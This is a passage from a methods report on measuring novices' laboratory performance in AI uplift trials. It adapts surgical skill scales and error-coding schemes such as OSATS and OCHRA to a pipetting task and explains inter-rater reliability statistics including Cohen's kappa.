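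Those are large differences for a rating based on a single video. But a quarter of 20 surgeons is only five people, however many patients they treated, and highly rated surgeons may differ in other ways. *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019) found that the top-rated quarter of 25 surgeons did about three times as many of these stomach operations a year as the bottom quarter. They were also far more likely to reinforce the line of staples and to check the stomach with an internal camera during the operation (83% against none for each). Their patients may have benefited from those choices as much as from the surgeons' technical skill. The ratings were not significantly related to overall complications, though patients of the top surgeons had fewer bleeds and repeat operations.

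Reviews of the whole field still support a link between surgeons' ratings and patients' results. Balvardi's systematic review found 11 studies that compared video ratings of practising surgeons with their patients' results. Better ratings were associated with fewer complications in six of the seven studies that measured them and fewer repeat operations in three of four, but with fewer readmissions in only one of four. Balvardi judged five of the 11 studies to be at high risk of bias, and none of the 11 involved open surgery.

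Woods and colleagues pooled results and estimated that the odds of a complication were 0.37 times as high with better-rated surgery (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.66). Caresyntax, a surgical technology company, sponsored their review. The estimate adds little independent support because the two reviews cover largely the same studies and Birkmeyer's dominates the pool. Some of the pooled figures look too precise. For bleeding, the interval runs only from 0.65 to 0.68, although the estimate comes from two studies of an uncommon event. Intervals that narrow can arise when two studies happen to agree closely, so they are not good evidence of precision.

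Ratings seem most strongly linked to early problems that clumsy technique could plausibly cause. In *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, patients of the best-rated surgeons had lost 67.2% of their excess weight a year after gastric bypass, almost the same as the 68.5% lost by patients of the worst-rated. Diabetes cleared up slightly more often among patients of the worst-rated surgeons. Ratings also may not carry over between tasks. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* reports that ratings of surgeons' gastric bypasses did not predict how their patients fared after sleeve gastrectomy, a related operation. By analogy, a trial shouldn't assume that people who pipette dye well will also be good at growing cells.

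The newest results are less favourable. *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes in Complex Robotic Surgery* (Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues, 2026) found that GEARS scores did not predict complications in 164 patients. At least two blinded experts scored the videos, but they saw only short key segments of operations that lasted four and a half hours on average. The scores also barely varied, with a mean of 19.9 and a standard deviation of 0.86 on a scale from 5 to 25, so they couldn't have predicted much. *Objective technical skills assessment in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Mainwaring, Guidozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 studies of ways to score gallbladder removal, 41 of which used human raters. The review concluded that no tool had enough evidence to serve as a gold standard, and that none of the studies had tested a tool's effect on patients.

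Moorthy and colleagues describe a smaller finding that may matter more for uplift trials. In one experiment, researchers judged the finished products of six tasks on bench models, and the quality of those products correlated with OSATS scores. Like an uplift trial, the experiment measured both process and product on the same tasks. Birkmeyer and colleagues had to use one video to represent several years of a surgeon's work, whereas a laboratory trial can compare the rating of each attempt at the dye task with the plate reader's result for the same 15 samples.

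### A version for the bench

*Using the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS) global rating scale*, a paper on surgical trainees in Japan, describes the global scale as applicable to any other skill. That is true of the format, but the items need adapting because several would penalise people for consulting an AI system, and one has no meaning for someone working alone.

| Surgical item | Possible bench item | What to watch for |
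|---|---|---|
| Respect for tissue | Care of samples and sterility | For dye, this means keeping samples from mixing; for cells, it also means keeping microbes out |
| Time and motion | Economy of movement | Rate only hands-on work, since reading and waiting are not wasted motion |
| Instrument handling | Pipette handling | The volume may be wrong even when the stroke looks right |
| Knowledge of instruments | Choice of equipment | Judge what the participant picks up, not whether they know its name |
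| Use of assistants | None | Leave it out |
| Flow and forward planning | Layout and order of work | Judge labels, layout and sequence, not pauses |
| Knowledge of the procedure | Soundness of the procedure | Score it separately, with the chat or search log |

Replacing "use of assistants" with "use of the AI" would be a mistake, because participants in the internet arm couldn't earn the marks and raters would have to know who was in which arm. The autonomy item in GOALS has a similar problem. Participants in the AI arm who ask a chatbot about every step aren't working autonomously, but the trial is meant to test whether such help improves their work.

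Scoring pauses requires similar care. A surgeon who often stops to discuss the next move gets a 1 for flow. If participants with AI stop more often to read, raters who follow the surgical wording would mark them down for using the AI, even if they then did everything correctly.

The last item in the table covers the plan, and the others mostly cover how someone carries it out. Balvardi notes that most surgical scales concentrate on physical skill and leave out much of the judgement that expertise involves. That narrowness is partly an advantage in an uplift trial, because a total that combined planning and execution would not show which kind of error participants made. Without the last item, the bench scale has five items and a total between 5 and 25.

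The descriptions should refer to things that a rater can see. For pipette handling in the dye task, they might read:

- **1:** In most transfers, something visible would make the volume wrong. For example, the tip draws in air, the plunger snaps back or liquid drips on the bench. The participant carries on without correcting it.
- **3:** Most transfers look sound. A few have a jerky stroke, a bubble or a drip, and the participant usually notices and repeats the transfer.
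- **5:** In every transfer the tip is tight and stays below the surface, and the plunger moves smoothly. The participant corrects any bubble or drip before moving on.

Woods and colleagues point out that raters have trouble with the flow item when part of an operation goes smoothly and part doesn't. Raters would have the same trouble with a participant who handles the first samples badly and the last ones well. If they gave separate marks for samples 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 15, they wouldn't have to average in their heads, and the marks would also show whether the participant improved.

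Totals can hide important differences. One person might score 20 by getting 4 on every item, and another by getting 5 for layout, 5 for equipment, 4 for care, 4 for economy of movement and only 2 for pipette handling. The second person is much more likely to fail the plate reader's test, so a trial should report the items as well as the total. However, Hiemstra found that the marks on a single form differed so little that the separate items added limited information. Raters may be basing every mark on one overall impression. Having them score one item across all the recordings before moving on to the next might help.

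Laboratory teachers use similar methods. Some chemistry courses have students film themselves pipetting, and instructors grade the videos. Medical schools hold practical exams with timed stations in laboratory subjects such as physiology. A trial team could take checklist items from the marking schemes for both, because the teachers who write them have seen what beginners get wrong. But a course tests whether students learned the procedure it taught them, so the team would have to remove any item that merely reflects one instructor's preference.

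This wording lacks the evidence that supports the surgical scales. Before using it, a team should pilot it on footage of novices and experienced technicians, and check the scores against the plate reader's results.

### Unusual techniques and crowded scores

One objection to global scales is that raters may give high marks for looking like an expert. The surgical descriptions encourage this because words such as "fluid" and "effortless" describe style. Raters could give a novice a low score for an odd but effective method and a polished performer a high score despite the wrong volumes. *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter to the journal that published Birkmeyer's study of the same title, notes that gastric bypass is a fairly standard operation and that the study's finding may not hold for other types of surgery. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative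 Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* acknowledges that its scoring does not account for certain variations in technique.

Pressing a pipette plunger to the second stop before drawing in liquid is usually a beginner's mistake, but experienced people sometimes do it deliberately. In reverse pipetting, which is useful for thick or foaming liquids, the user draws in extra liquid and then dispenses only to the first stop, which delivers the correct volume and leaves the surplus in the tip. A description that said "presses to the first stop before drawing" would penalise this sound method, so the description for pipette handling refers to whether the volume would be wrong.

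Descriptions like that remove much of the problem, but style can still sway raters. The team can check the ratings against accuracy measured with the plate reader, a check that surgeons seldom have. If people rated high for economy of movement are no more accurate than people rated low, the team can drop the item or report it only as a description of style. This check should use pilot data, because a team that chose its items after seeing the trial's results could pick those that favoured the AI.

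A more serious objection is that nearly all novices may score close to the bottom. OSATS was designed for surgical residents, who have been through medical school and some training. *Advances in Pediatric Surgery Simulation-Based Training* reports that experienced trainees' scores crowd at the top, and the narrow spread of scores that Favazza and colleagues found may be another example. In an uplift trial, scores would crowd at the bottom instead, which could hide a real effect of AI. For example, the description of a 1 for pipette handling covers both someone who spoils 14 of 15 transfers and someone who spoils 9. If AI helped every participant improve from 14 spoiled transfers to 9, the item would show no difference between the arms.

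Hiemstra's results are somewhat reassuring because scores rose measurably within a few repeats of a procedure, but her residents were in their fourth year of specialist training. It would be better to base the scale's descriptions on novices. Using pilot footage, a team could define 3 as a typical beginner's attempt, 5 as a competent technician's, and 1 as work clearly worse than most beginners'. Participants' scores would then have room to rise or fall. Active Site's easier milestone for the dye task was a comparable adjustment to a product measure.

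The drawback is that a 3 in one trial would no longer mean the same as a 3 in another trial or in surgery. Teams could share a few reference recordings with agreed scores to show others what each level looks like. Even a well-defined item has only five levels, so detecting small gains may require a finer measure, such as a count of individual errors.

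## Defining and coding errors and protocol deviations

To count errors, a rater has to know what the right action was. Surgeons mostly agree on how to remove a gallbladder, so a surgical rater can start from the standard steps. The novices at Active Site and Los Alamos had a goal but no procedure, and each pieced one together from a chatbot or the web. If one of them puts 150 microlitres of dye into a tube, a rater can't call it an error without first choosing something to compare it with.

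### Three possible references

A trial team could compare a participant's actions with an expert's protocol, the AI's advice or the participant's own written plan, and the choice can change whether an action counts as a deviation. Suppose the protocol called for 100 microlitres, the chatbot suggested 150, and the participant wrote down 150 and dispensed it. The participant deviated from the protocol but followed the advice and the plan. If the participant had instead misread the dial and dispensed 100 by accident, the action would have matched the protocol but deviated from the advice and the plan.

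Surgical educators usually define errors against an expert's version of the procedure. In *Metric-Based Simulation Training to Proficiency for Endovascular Thrombectomy in Ischemic Stroke*, specialists first agreed on a "reference approach", a straightforward and accepted way to do the procedure, and then listed its steps and possible errors. A bench protocol also needs tolerances. The plate reader's pass mark for the dye is 5%, but errors can add up across transfers, so the protocol might allow an error of no more than 2% in each.

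Deviations are hard to define because there are several good ways to make the same samples. *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (Bacharidis and Argyros, 2025) reviews software that looks for mistakes in videos of tasks such as cooking and assembly. It lists this among the main unsolved problems, because an unusual order of steps may be acceptable. For the dye, the experts could write a separate protocol for each sound route, and the rater would use whichever one the participant was evidently attempting. If none fits, the rater would apply only the rules common to all of them.

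To judge whether participants followed the chatbot's advice, raters need the chat log and a rule for contradictory answers, since a chatbot may give one volume and then a different one minutes later. The simplest rule is to use the latest relevant answer before the action. Participants in the internet arm have no chatbot, but their search log may show which web page they were working from, and raters can compare their actions with that page instead.

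A written plan is the best record of what a participant meant to do, and staff can ask participants in both arms to write one. But writing a plan might improve their work, and a novice's plan will leave out important details, such as how deep to insert the pipette tip. A participant can also follow a plan exactly even if the plan could never have worked.

The main error count should therefore use the expert protocol, because it alone sets the same standard for everyone. The advice and the plan help to trace where an error came from. The experts should finish the protocol before they see any footage from the trial, or they may write it to fit what one arm did.

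### Advice right or wrong, followed or not

A team with both an expert protocol and a chat log can sort each step by whether the advice was right and whether the participant's action matched it.

| | Action matched the advice | Action did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | The step goes well. The AI may have helped, although the participant might have managed without it | The AI supplied the right answer, but it made no difference at the bench. A more accurate model would not help |
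| Advice wrong | The participant makes a planning error that the AI caused or reinforced. A more accurate model would help | The participant spotted the mistake, used a better source or got lucky, or else made a different error |

If most failures follow wrong advice, novices may do much better as soon as models improve. If most occur despite right advice, the problem lies in how participants read or carry out the advice, and the team needs to find out which. It is plausible, given the complaints about o1 at Los Alamos, that a participant never finished reading a long answer. A shorter answer would fix that. If the participant read the advice but fumbled when trying to follow it, practice would probably help more than any text.

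Wrong advice that a participant ignores is easy to overlook, because the participant may make no error. If participants often ignore wrong advice, a count of bad answers in transcripts such as Active Site's will overstate the harm those answers did.

Some advice is hard to place in the table. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test software that repairs faulty laboratory protocols before a person or a robot carries them out. They test it on four kinds of fault: a wrong quantity or material, a missing step, two steps that contradict each other, and an instruction too vague to act on, such as adding "an appropriate amount" of a liquid. A missing step should count as wrong advice. If the chatbot never mentions mixing and the participant never mixes, the participant has followed wrong advice. Vague advice needs its own category because nobody can say whether an action matches it.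 At Los Alamos, ChatGPT's advice referred to red buttons that did not exist, so it was wrong and nobody could have followed it.

Li and colleagues also collected real errors from protocols written by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. People in the internet arm may well find faulty procedures too, so the team should fill in the same table for both arms. Otherwise, it can't tell how many planning errors people would have made without AI assistance.

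### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) supplies the usual vocabulary for the causes of errors. It divides them by what the person intended:

- A slip is an action that goes wrong through inattention, such as setting the dial to 210 when aiming for 200.
- A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to mix a tube after an interruption.
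- A mistake is a wrong plan, such as measuring out a miscalculated volume with great precision.
- A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or good practice, such as reusing a dirty tip to save time.

Slips and lapses are execution errors, and mistakes are planning errors. Violations are neither, because the person knew the right plan and chose not to follow it. They need their own code because better information would not prevent them. A violation at the bench still counts as a deviation from the laboratory protocol, not a breach of the trial's rules.

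Reason's scheme has a gap for novices, because his slips happen mostly in routines that people have practised until they hardly need to think. A beginner who lets the plunger snap back may be concentrating hard but lack the skill. That is still an execution error, but a rater should note it separately from slips if possible, because it bears most directly on the dispute about tacit knowledge.

Video rarely shows which of these causes is at work. Someone who leaves a tube unmixed may have forgotten, not known that mixing mattered, or not bothered. The same problem arises in surgery. Bonrath, Gordon and Grantcharov (2015), in *Characterising 'near miss' events in complex laparoscopic surgery through video analysis*, point out that putting a stapler across the bowel at the wrong angle looks like poor technique but often comes from misreading the anatomy or not knowing the procedure. Romero-Severson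 and colleagues advise observers not to guess what participants are thinking. It therefore makes sense to start by coding what happened, to add a cause only if the plan, the log or the participant's other actions support one, and to allow "cause unknown" as a code.

### OCHRA

Observational Clinical Human Reliability Assessment (OCHRA) comes from a branch of engineering that predicts how people might fail in places such as nuclear power stations. Tang and Cuschieri (2020), in *Objective assessment of surgical operative performance by observational clinical human reliability analysis*, trace its first use in keyhole surgery to 1998. Their own group in Dundee then adapted it to record the errors surgeons actually make. A rater works roughly as follows:

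1. Split the operation into phases, and each phase into steps and smaller tasks.
2. Watch the unedited recording and mark the time of every error.
3. Choose an error mode, which describes how the action went wrong.
4. Note the instrument involved and what the error led to, such as bleeding.
5. Note how the surgeon recovered, or that the surgeon carried on.

The error modes form two groups. Between-step errors include leaving a step out, finishing only part of it, repeating it, replacing it with another, adding an unnecessary step or doing steps in the wrong order. Within-step errors include using too much or too little force, moving in the wrong direction and working on the wrong object. OCHRA calls these groups "procedural" and "execution" errors. These labels are confusing in an uplift trial, where a forgotten step, which OCHRA counts as procedural, is an execution error because the participant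 failed to carry out the plan.

An error is consequential if it causes harm or takes extra time to correct. An inconsequential error does neither, but might have under slightly different circumstances.

In *Association of skill and errors with outcomes in robotic rectal cancer surgery*, Boal, Reali and colleagues (2025) used the method on 30 operations. They excluded instrument clashes and needles held out of view, which were frequent but seldom mattered. That left 538 errors, a median of 13 per operation: 279 near misses, 256 minor consequential errors and three major ones. Marking up 110 hours of video took 181 hours. Major errors were associated with complications (P = 0.031), but there were only three major errors, so a few more patients could easily change the finding.

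An older study in Tang and Cuschieri's review found a link between errors and outcomes, based on more data. Across 20 rectal cancer operations with 335 errors in total, operations with more errors also had more blood loss (correlation 0.61), and error counts were related to the quality of the tissue removed (0.52). However, a difficult operation could cause both the errors and the bleeding.

The surgeons in Boal's study were mostly very experienced, and they left out a step only 11 times. By contrast, 60 trainees removing gallbladders in a skills laboratory made 1,067 errors, 331 of them consequential. Omitted steps, steps in the wrong order and excessive force accounted for 92% of the consequential errors. By analogy, a code list for laboratory novices needs to cover omissions and order at least as carefully as handling.

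The review also includes an experiment much like a small uplift trial. Twenty novices tied knots with keyhole instruments, some with a checklist and some without. The checklist group made significantly fewer errors in four of the five stages, so error coding can detect an effect of written help on beginners' manual work even with 20 people.

Counts are much harder to compare between studies. The table gives the results of four studies of gallbladder removal that used OCHRA or the method it grew out of. The first two, which share three authors, come from Tang and Cuschieri's review. The other two are *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Alvarez Tiburcio, Gonzalez Gomez and colleagues, 2026) and *3D laparoscopy does not reduce operative duration or errors*, a randomised trial of surgical displays.

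| Study | Operations | Errors | Errors per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 1998 | 20 | 189 | 9.5 |
| Later study, 2004 | 200 | 2,242 | 11.2 |
| Alvarez Tiburcio and colleagues | 106 | 705 | 6.7 |
| Trial of 3D displays | 99 | 92 | 0.9 |

Surgeons and patients vary, but a twelvefold difference is probably due in large part to how each team defined an error. The mix of error types also differed. Within-step errors made up 75% of the total in the display trial but only a few per cent in the study by Alvarez Tiburcio and colleagues.

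Even the term "consequential error" can be used inconsistently. Tang and Cuschieri report 7,869 consequential errors in 719 operations, with a range of 4 to 34 per operation, but their table includes 16 cataract operations with only seven consequential errors in total, an average of less than one per operation. The figure of 7,869 looks more like a count of all errors.

### The Generic Error Rating Tool

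Raters using the Generic Error Rating Tool classify each error by one of nine kinds of task, such as grasping or suturing, and one of four mechanisms: too much force or distance, too little of either, a poor view, or an instrument pointing the wrong way. They don't need a list of steps for each operation. They count injuries and other mishaps separately, as "events". *Error rating tool to identify and analyse technical errors and events* (Bonrath, Zevin and colleagues, 2013) reports a median of 35 errors and three events per operation in 25 gastric bypasses rated with the tool.

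Bonrath, Gordon and Grantcharov later worked backwards from events to the errors that caused them. They found 66 events in 38 of 54 recordings of the same operation, and had two surgeons independently decide which error had caused each one. Excessive force or distance while grasping or dissecting caused 20 of the events. In 25 of the 38 operations, the surgeon had to repair something, which took a median of 111 seconds. A trial team could likewise start from the bad reading of a failed dye sample and search the footage for its cause. This method is quick, but it misses every error that did no harm.

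Evidence linking these counts to patient outcomes is weak. The systematic review *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* cites one study that compared them with complications and found no significant relationship for errors, events or repairs. *Error-based assessment of technical performance in pediatric laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair* (Sanmoto, Kawami and colleagues, 2025) found more errors in operations with lower OSATS scores (a median of 13 against 8.5). But the same two surgeons counted the errors and gave the OSATS scores, so a poor impression of an operation could have affected both.

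A bigger drawback for laboratory work is that none of the tool's four mechanisms covers skipped steps. This gap may not matter much when scoring surgeons who know the operation, but it would when scoring novices.

### Yes/no metrics

A third method, associated with the behavioural scientist Anthony Gallagher, leaves the rater as little room for judgement as possible. Each metric describes a visible event, and the rater records only whether it happened. The metrics include steps and errors, and errors likely to do real harm are classed as critical.

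Kallidaikurichi Srinivasan, Gallagher and colleagues (2018), in *Proficiency-based progression training*, show how much work goes into wording error definitions. They studied epidurals, in which an anaesthetist places a fine tube in the lower back to relieve labour pain. Three experts met five times, watched recordings of experts and novices, and wrote 74 metrics, each describing an error. They then scored two videos separately, discussed every disagreement and refined the list. After comparing eight experts with eight novices, the team set a pass mark of no critical errors and no more total errors than the experts' average.

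The team then randomly assigned trainees either to practise on a simulator until they reached that mark or to have ordinary simulator training. Fourteen trainees finished and provided data on 140 epidurals. The failure rate was 13.3% after training with the metrics and 28.7% after ordinary training (P = 0.04).

Of the three methods, this one has the best evidence of benefit to patients, but the evidence is indirect. It suggests that teaching people to avoid the listed errors helps, but it doesn't show that each error predicts a failed epidural. The metrics group also had to pass a written test and keep practising until they were good enough. The analysis appears to treat the 140 epidurals as independent although only 14 people performed them, so the P value is probably too small.

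Counting completed steps seems less informative than counting errors. *Intraoperative robotic-assisted low anterior rectal resection performance assessment using procedure-specific binary metrics* (Gómez Ruiz, Tou and colleagues, 2022) divides an operation into 129 steps and lists about 200 possible errors. Novice and experienced surgeons did not differ significantly in the number of steps they completed. Their error counts differed more. The team split the experienced surgeons into a low-error group, which averaged 11 errors, and a high-error group, which averaged 20, while the novices averaged 16. Some of that difference was inevitable because the team used the error counts to form the groups.

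A raw error count can make the worst performers look better than they are, and this problem would be worse in an uplift trial. It arose in *Development and validation of objective performance metrics for robot-assisted basic surgical skills*, by Beatrici, Santarelli and colleagues (2026). They had 12 novices and 12 experts stitch a chicken's stomach to its lower gut with a surgical robot, and scored them against a list of 20 errors and four critical errors. Novices made 10.7 errors on average and experts 8.1, which was not a significant difference. But some critical errors, such as snapping the thread, can end the task early, leaving fewer chances to make other errors. Among participants with no critical errors, novices averaged 12.3 errors and experts 8.1, which was a significant difference.

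For bench work, the best choice is probably to take OCHRA's error modes, which include omissions, and word them as yes/no metrics.

### Untrained people and laboratories

All these methods were made for clinicians. Studies of HIV self-tests and malaria rapid tests involve people more like the novices in an uplift trial. An observer watches an untrained person work from a leaflet, marks each step against a checklist and checks whether the person reads the result correctly. Possible errors include taking too little blood, adding the wrong number of drops of liquid and reading the strip too early or too late.

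Using a home test is much like pipetting from written instructions as a novice, but the leaflet supplies the protocol, the kit has only a few steps, and most kits have a control line that shows whether the test ran properly. A novice diluting dye has none of these aids, so error rates from home tests would probably underestimate those in a laboratory.

Hospital laboratories have studied their own errors for decades, mostly through incident records. In these records, errors tend to be more common in collecting, labelling and handling samples than in the analysis itself, which is a good reason to code tube choice and labelling as well as pipetting. But the records include only errors that trained staff made and somebody noticed.

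Cooking may also be a better model than surgery for coding timing and temperature errors in laboratory work. Bacharidis and Argyros describe a set of cooking videos whose error categories include these two, alongside omissions, order and technique. Many laboratory procedures depend on timing and temperature, and a code list adapted only from surgery could easily leave them out.

### A code list for the bench

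The following list has eight codes, each with its own error opportunities.

| Code | Example | One opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | Leaves a tube unmixed | Each required step |
| Repeated | Adds dye to the same tube twice | Each step that should happen once |
| Out of order | Draws from a tube before mixing it | Each pair of steps whose order matters |
| Wrong item | Uses another colourless liquid instead of water | Each choice of liquid, tube or tool |
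| Wrong amount | Adds 350 microlitres instead of 300 | Each transfer |
| Wrong time | None in the dye task; elsewhere, ends an incubation early | Each timed step |
| Contamination | Touches the bench with a tip and then uses it | Each transfer |
| Misread instrument | Sets the dial to 210, believing that it reads 200 | Each setting or reading |

If one action fits two codes, the rater should use the code for the error that happened first. Misreading the dial and then dispensing the wrong volume counts as one error, a misread instrument. Contamination means visible contact that could have contaminated the sample.

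Each entry should also include the time, the tube, any recovery and the consequence. A participant who notices a bubble, empties the tip and draws again is repeating an action to correct an error. Bacharidis and Argyros treat corrective actions as a separate category, and note that a rater can recognise one only by looking back at the preceding actions. Raters should lock their codes before seeing the plate reader's results, or they will search harder for errors in tubes that failed.

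### Coding one attempt

Suppose a participant in the AI arm prepares five strengths of dye, with three tubes of each. The tubes get 500, 400, 300, 200 or 100 microlitres of dye, and enough water to bring the total to 1,000. The reference protocol has six steps per tube: set the dial for water, add the water, set the dial for dye, fit a new tip, add the dye, and mix. That makes 90 steps for the 15 tubes. The rater's entries might look like this:

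| Tube | What happens | Code | Consequence | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Goes on to tube 3 without mixing | Omitted | Reading is too low | Lapse |
| 5 | Draws in a bubble, empties the tip and draws again | Wrong amount | Corrected | Unsteady handling |
| 7, 8 and 9 | Adds 350 microlitres of dye to each instead of 300 | Wrong amount (three errors) | Readings are too high | Wrong volume from the chatbot |
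| 13 to 15 | Makes these before tubes 10 to 12 | None | None | Harmless deviation |
| 10 | Sets the dial to 210 instead of 200, then corrects it before drawing | Misread instrument | Corrected | Slip |
| 12 | Brushes the bench with the tip and carries on | Contamination | None | Unknown |

The attempt had seven errors in 90 steps, a rate of 7.8%. Six were consequential, because four changed a result and two needed correcting. Rates for single codes are more informative than the overall rate. For example, four of the 30 transfers used the wrong amount, a rate of 13%.

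The evidence for the causes in the last column varies. The participant mixed the other 14 tubes, so forgetting is the best explanation for tube 2. For tubes 7 to 9, the chat log contains the wrong volume. That error made those samples about 11% too strong (350 parts in 1,050 instead of 300 in 1,000), so they fail the plate reader's test even though they match exactly. There is no evidence of whether the participant noticed the tip touching the bench.

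One wrong answer from the chatbot therefore produced three of the seven errors. The answer looks like a major source of trouble when errors are counted by action, but it is a single planning error when they are counted by cause. The team should report both counts. If the chatbot had given the right volume, the error rate would have been 4.4%, but the attempt might still have failed because of the unmixed tube.

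The denominator also accounts for unfinished work. If this participant had given up after tube 6, the count would have fallen from seven errors to two, which would look like a large improvement. The rate would have fallen only from 7.8% to 5.6% (two errors in 36 steps). Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, which would give everyone similar opportunities.

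Error rates are comparable only between people scored against the same list of steps. An attempt with seven errors in 90 steps has an error rate of 7.8%. If the protocol split each step in two, the same attempt would have seven errors in 180 steps, a rate of 3.9%.

### Harmless and helpful deviations

Making tubes 13 to 15 early departs from the protocol but isn't an error, because it couldn't have affected the result. Touching the tip to the bench is an error even though it did no harm this time, because it might have if the bench had been contaminated. A rater can separate these cases by asking whether the same action could plausibly spoil the same task on another day.

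Without that distinction, an error rate can be seriously misleading. Alvarez Tiburcio and colleagues found errors in 22% of 3,180 surgical steps performed by qualified surgeons. But most were repeated or additional steps, and they were more common when disease had made the operation harder. They suggest the surgeons may have been adapting sensibly to difficult anatomy. No patient had a bile duct injury, the most feared complication of this operation.

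Novices can also improve on the protocol. Someone might practise with plain water first, weigh a tube to check the volume or make a spare sample. OCHRA's "unnecessary step" category would count all of these as errors. If chatbots tend to recommend extra checks, this could bias an uplift trial by giving the AI arm more "errors" for being more careful. The experts should list acceptable extra steps in advance, and raters should record any others as deviations until someone who doesn't know the participant's trial arm has judged them.

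Other cases depend on where raters set the threshold for an error. Boal and colleagues describe a surgeon who pulls tissue to the ideal tension for cutting but causes a little bleeding, which one rater might call an error and another might not. A similar case at the bench is a tiny drop left on the outside of a pipette tip. A team can settle many such cases by testing how much the deviation affects the reading.

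### Should serious errors count for more?

An unmixed tube matters more than a misread dial that the participant corrects at once, but the choice of how much more weight to give it can change which participant scores worse. Suppose one person spoils a tube and makes two harmless errors, while another makes six harmless errors. If a spoiled tube counts as three harmless errors, the first person scores 5 and the second 6. If it counts as five, the first person scores 7, which is worse than the second.

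Surgeons haven't agreed on how to weight errors either. The *EAES classification of intraoperative adverse events*, from a European surgical association, grades consequential events by what it takes to correct them. This ranks the events but doesn't show how much worse one grade is than the next. Boal and colleagues tried weights that rise steadily with severity and weights that rise exponentially. Their abstract links the weighted scores to longer operations (P = 0.025), but their results section gives that P value for instrument clashes and hidden needles, which were associated with shorter operations. *Evaluation of objective tools and artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*, a systematic review, found that studies vary widely in how they define and measure errors. Many studies combine errors into a composite score, and one used arbitrary time penalties.

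Severity also depends on the task. A pipette tip that touches a clean bench will rarely spoil dye, but could ruin a dish of cells. If a team weights errors by how badly they affected the plate reader's result, the weighted score becomes partly a product measure, and its agreement with that result would be unsurprising.

Harmless errors are still worth coding because they may be a warning of consequential ones. In the operations that Boal and colleagues coded, near misses and minor consequential errors were closely correlated (0.82), though longer operations leave more room for both. A single total can also hide differences between types of error. In the trial of surgical displays, the two arms had almost the same number of errors (47 and 45), but surgeons perforated the gallbladder six times with the 3D display and 15 times with the 2D display (P = 0.034). With so many kinds of error to compare,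 that difference may be due to chance.

It seems best to report separate, unweighted counts of errors that changed a result, errors the participant corrected and errors that had no effect. A team that wants a single score should fix the weights before the trial starts, then check whether the comparison between arms gives a similar result with other reasonable weights.

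## How far raters agree

Two people who code the same dye attempt will rarely produce the same list of errors. One may see a drip that the other misses, or both may see it but only one may think it worth marking. Inter-rater reliability is how far independent raters give the same work the same score. If it is low, a difference between the trial's arms could partly reflect who scored which recording. The evidence comes from surgery, dentistry and studies of behaviour, and applies to laboratory work only by analogy.

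### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of judgements on which two raters agree. Suppose raters A and B review the same 200 error opportunities from several dye attempts and decide for each whether an error occurred.

| | B marks an error | B marks none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks an error | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| A marks none | 4 | 180 | 184 |
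| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

The raters agree on 190 of the 200 opportunities, or 95%, but most of that agreement comes from opportunities where nothing went wrong. A rater who marked no deviations would still agree with rater A 92% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

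Rater A marks an error on 8% of opportunities and rater B on 7%. If their marks were unrelated, both would mark an error 0.08 × 0.07 = 0.6% of the time, and neither would 0.92 × 0.93 = 85.6% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 86.1%. With observed agreement of 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.861) ÷ (1 − 0.861), or about 0.64. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when one rater never marks an error and the other sometimes does.

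The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes, repeats a popular guide that calls 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 good and anything higher very good. It also gives a formula for the standard error, where p is the observed agreement, c the chance agreement and n the number of judgements:

- standard error = √[p(1 − p) ÷ (n(1 − c)²)]

For the dye example, the standard error is 0.11, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 0.86, which covers all three labels. The interval is probably still too narrow, because the formula treats the 200 judgements as independent, but they come from only a few people's attempts.

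The labels for kappa values are doubtful. Bakeman (2022) argues in *KappaAcc* that no single value of kappa is good enough everywhere, and that researchers should ask how accurate two raters would have to be to produce the kappa they observed. In his example, two observers sort 120 events into five categories and reach a kappa of 0.61, which would require raters who are right 82% of the time. The dye example has a nearly identical kappa of 0.64, but the same method gives an accuracy of about 96%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the sleeping rater would be right more than 90% of the time.

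### Rare errors

Kappa tends to be low when errors are rare. The University of York's notes show why with a simple model. Suppose each rater judges 95% of opportunities correctly, whether or not an error occurred. The two raters will then agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²) however common errors are, but kappa will change a great deal:

| Opportunities with an error | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
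|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 20% | 90.5% | 0.73 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 |

The raters in the last row really are doing badly, although researchers often treat these low values as a quirk of the formula. Given 1,000 opportunities and 10 real errors, each rater would catch nine or ten of them and also mark about 50 errors that never happened. Real raters probably mark far fewer false errors, since it is easier to miss a real drip than to see one that never happened. If each rater missed a fifth of the real errors but wrongly marked only one in 1,000 error-free opportunities, kappa would be about 0.71, even with real errors at 1% of opportunities.

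Some teams switch to an index that depends less on how common errors are. In *Development and preliminary validation*, six surgeons rated steps of 20 hernia repairs as safe or unsafe, and their agreement, measured with Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.65 to 0.97. On the dye table, the unweighted version of that index is 0.94, while kappa is 0.64. A team could therefore choose an index because it gives a higher value. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark warn of this, noting that the label for a single dataset can range from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient.

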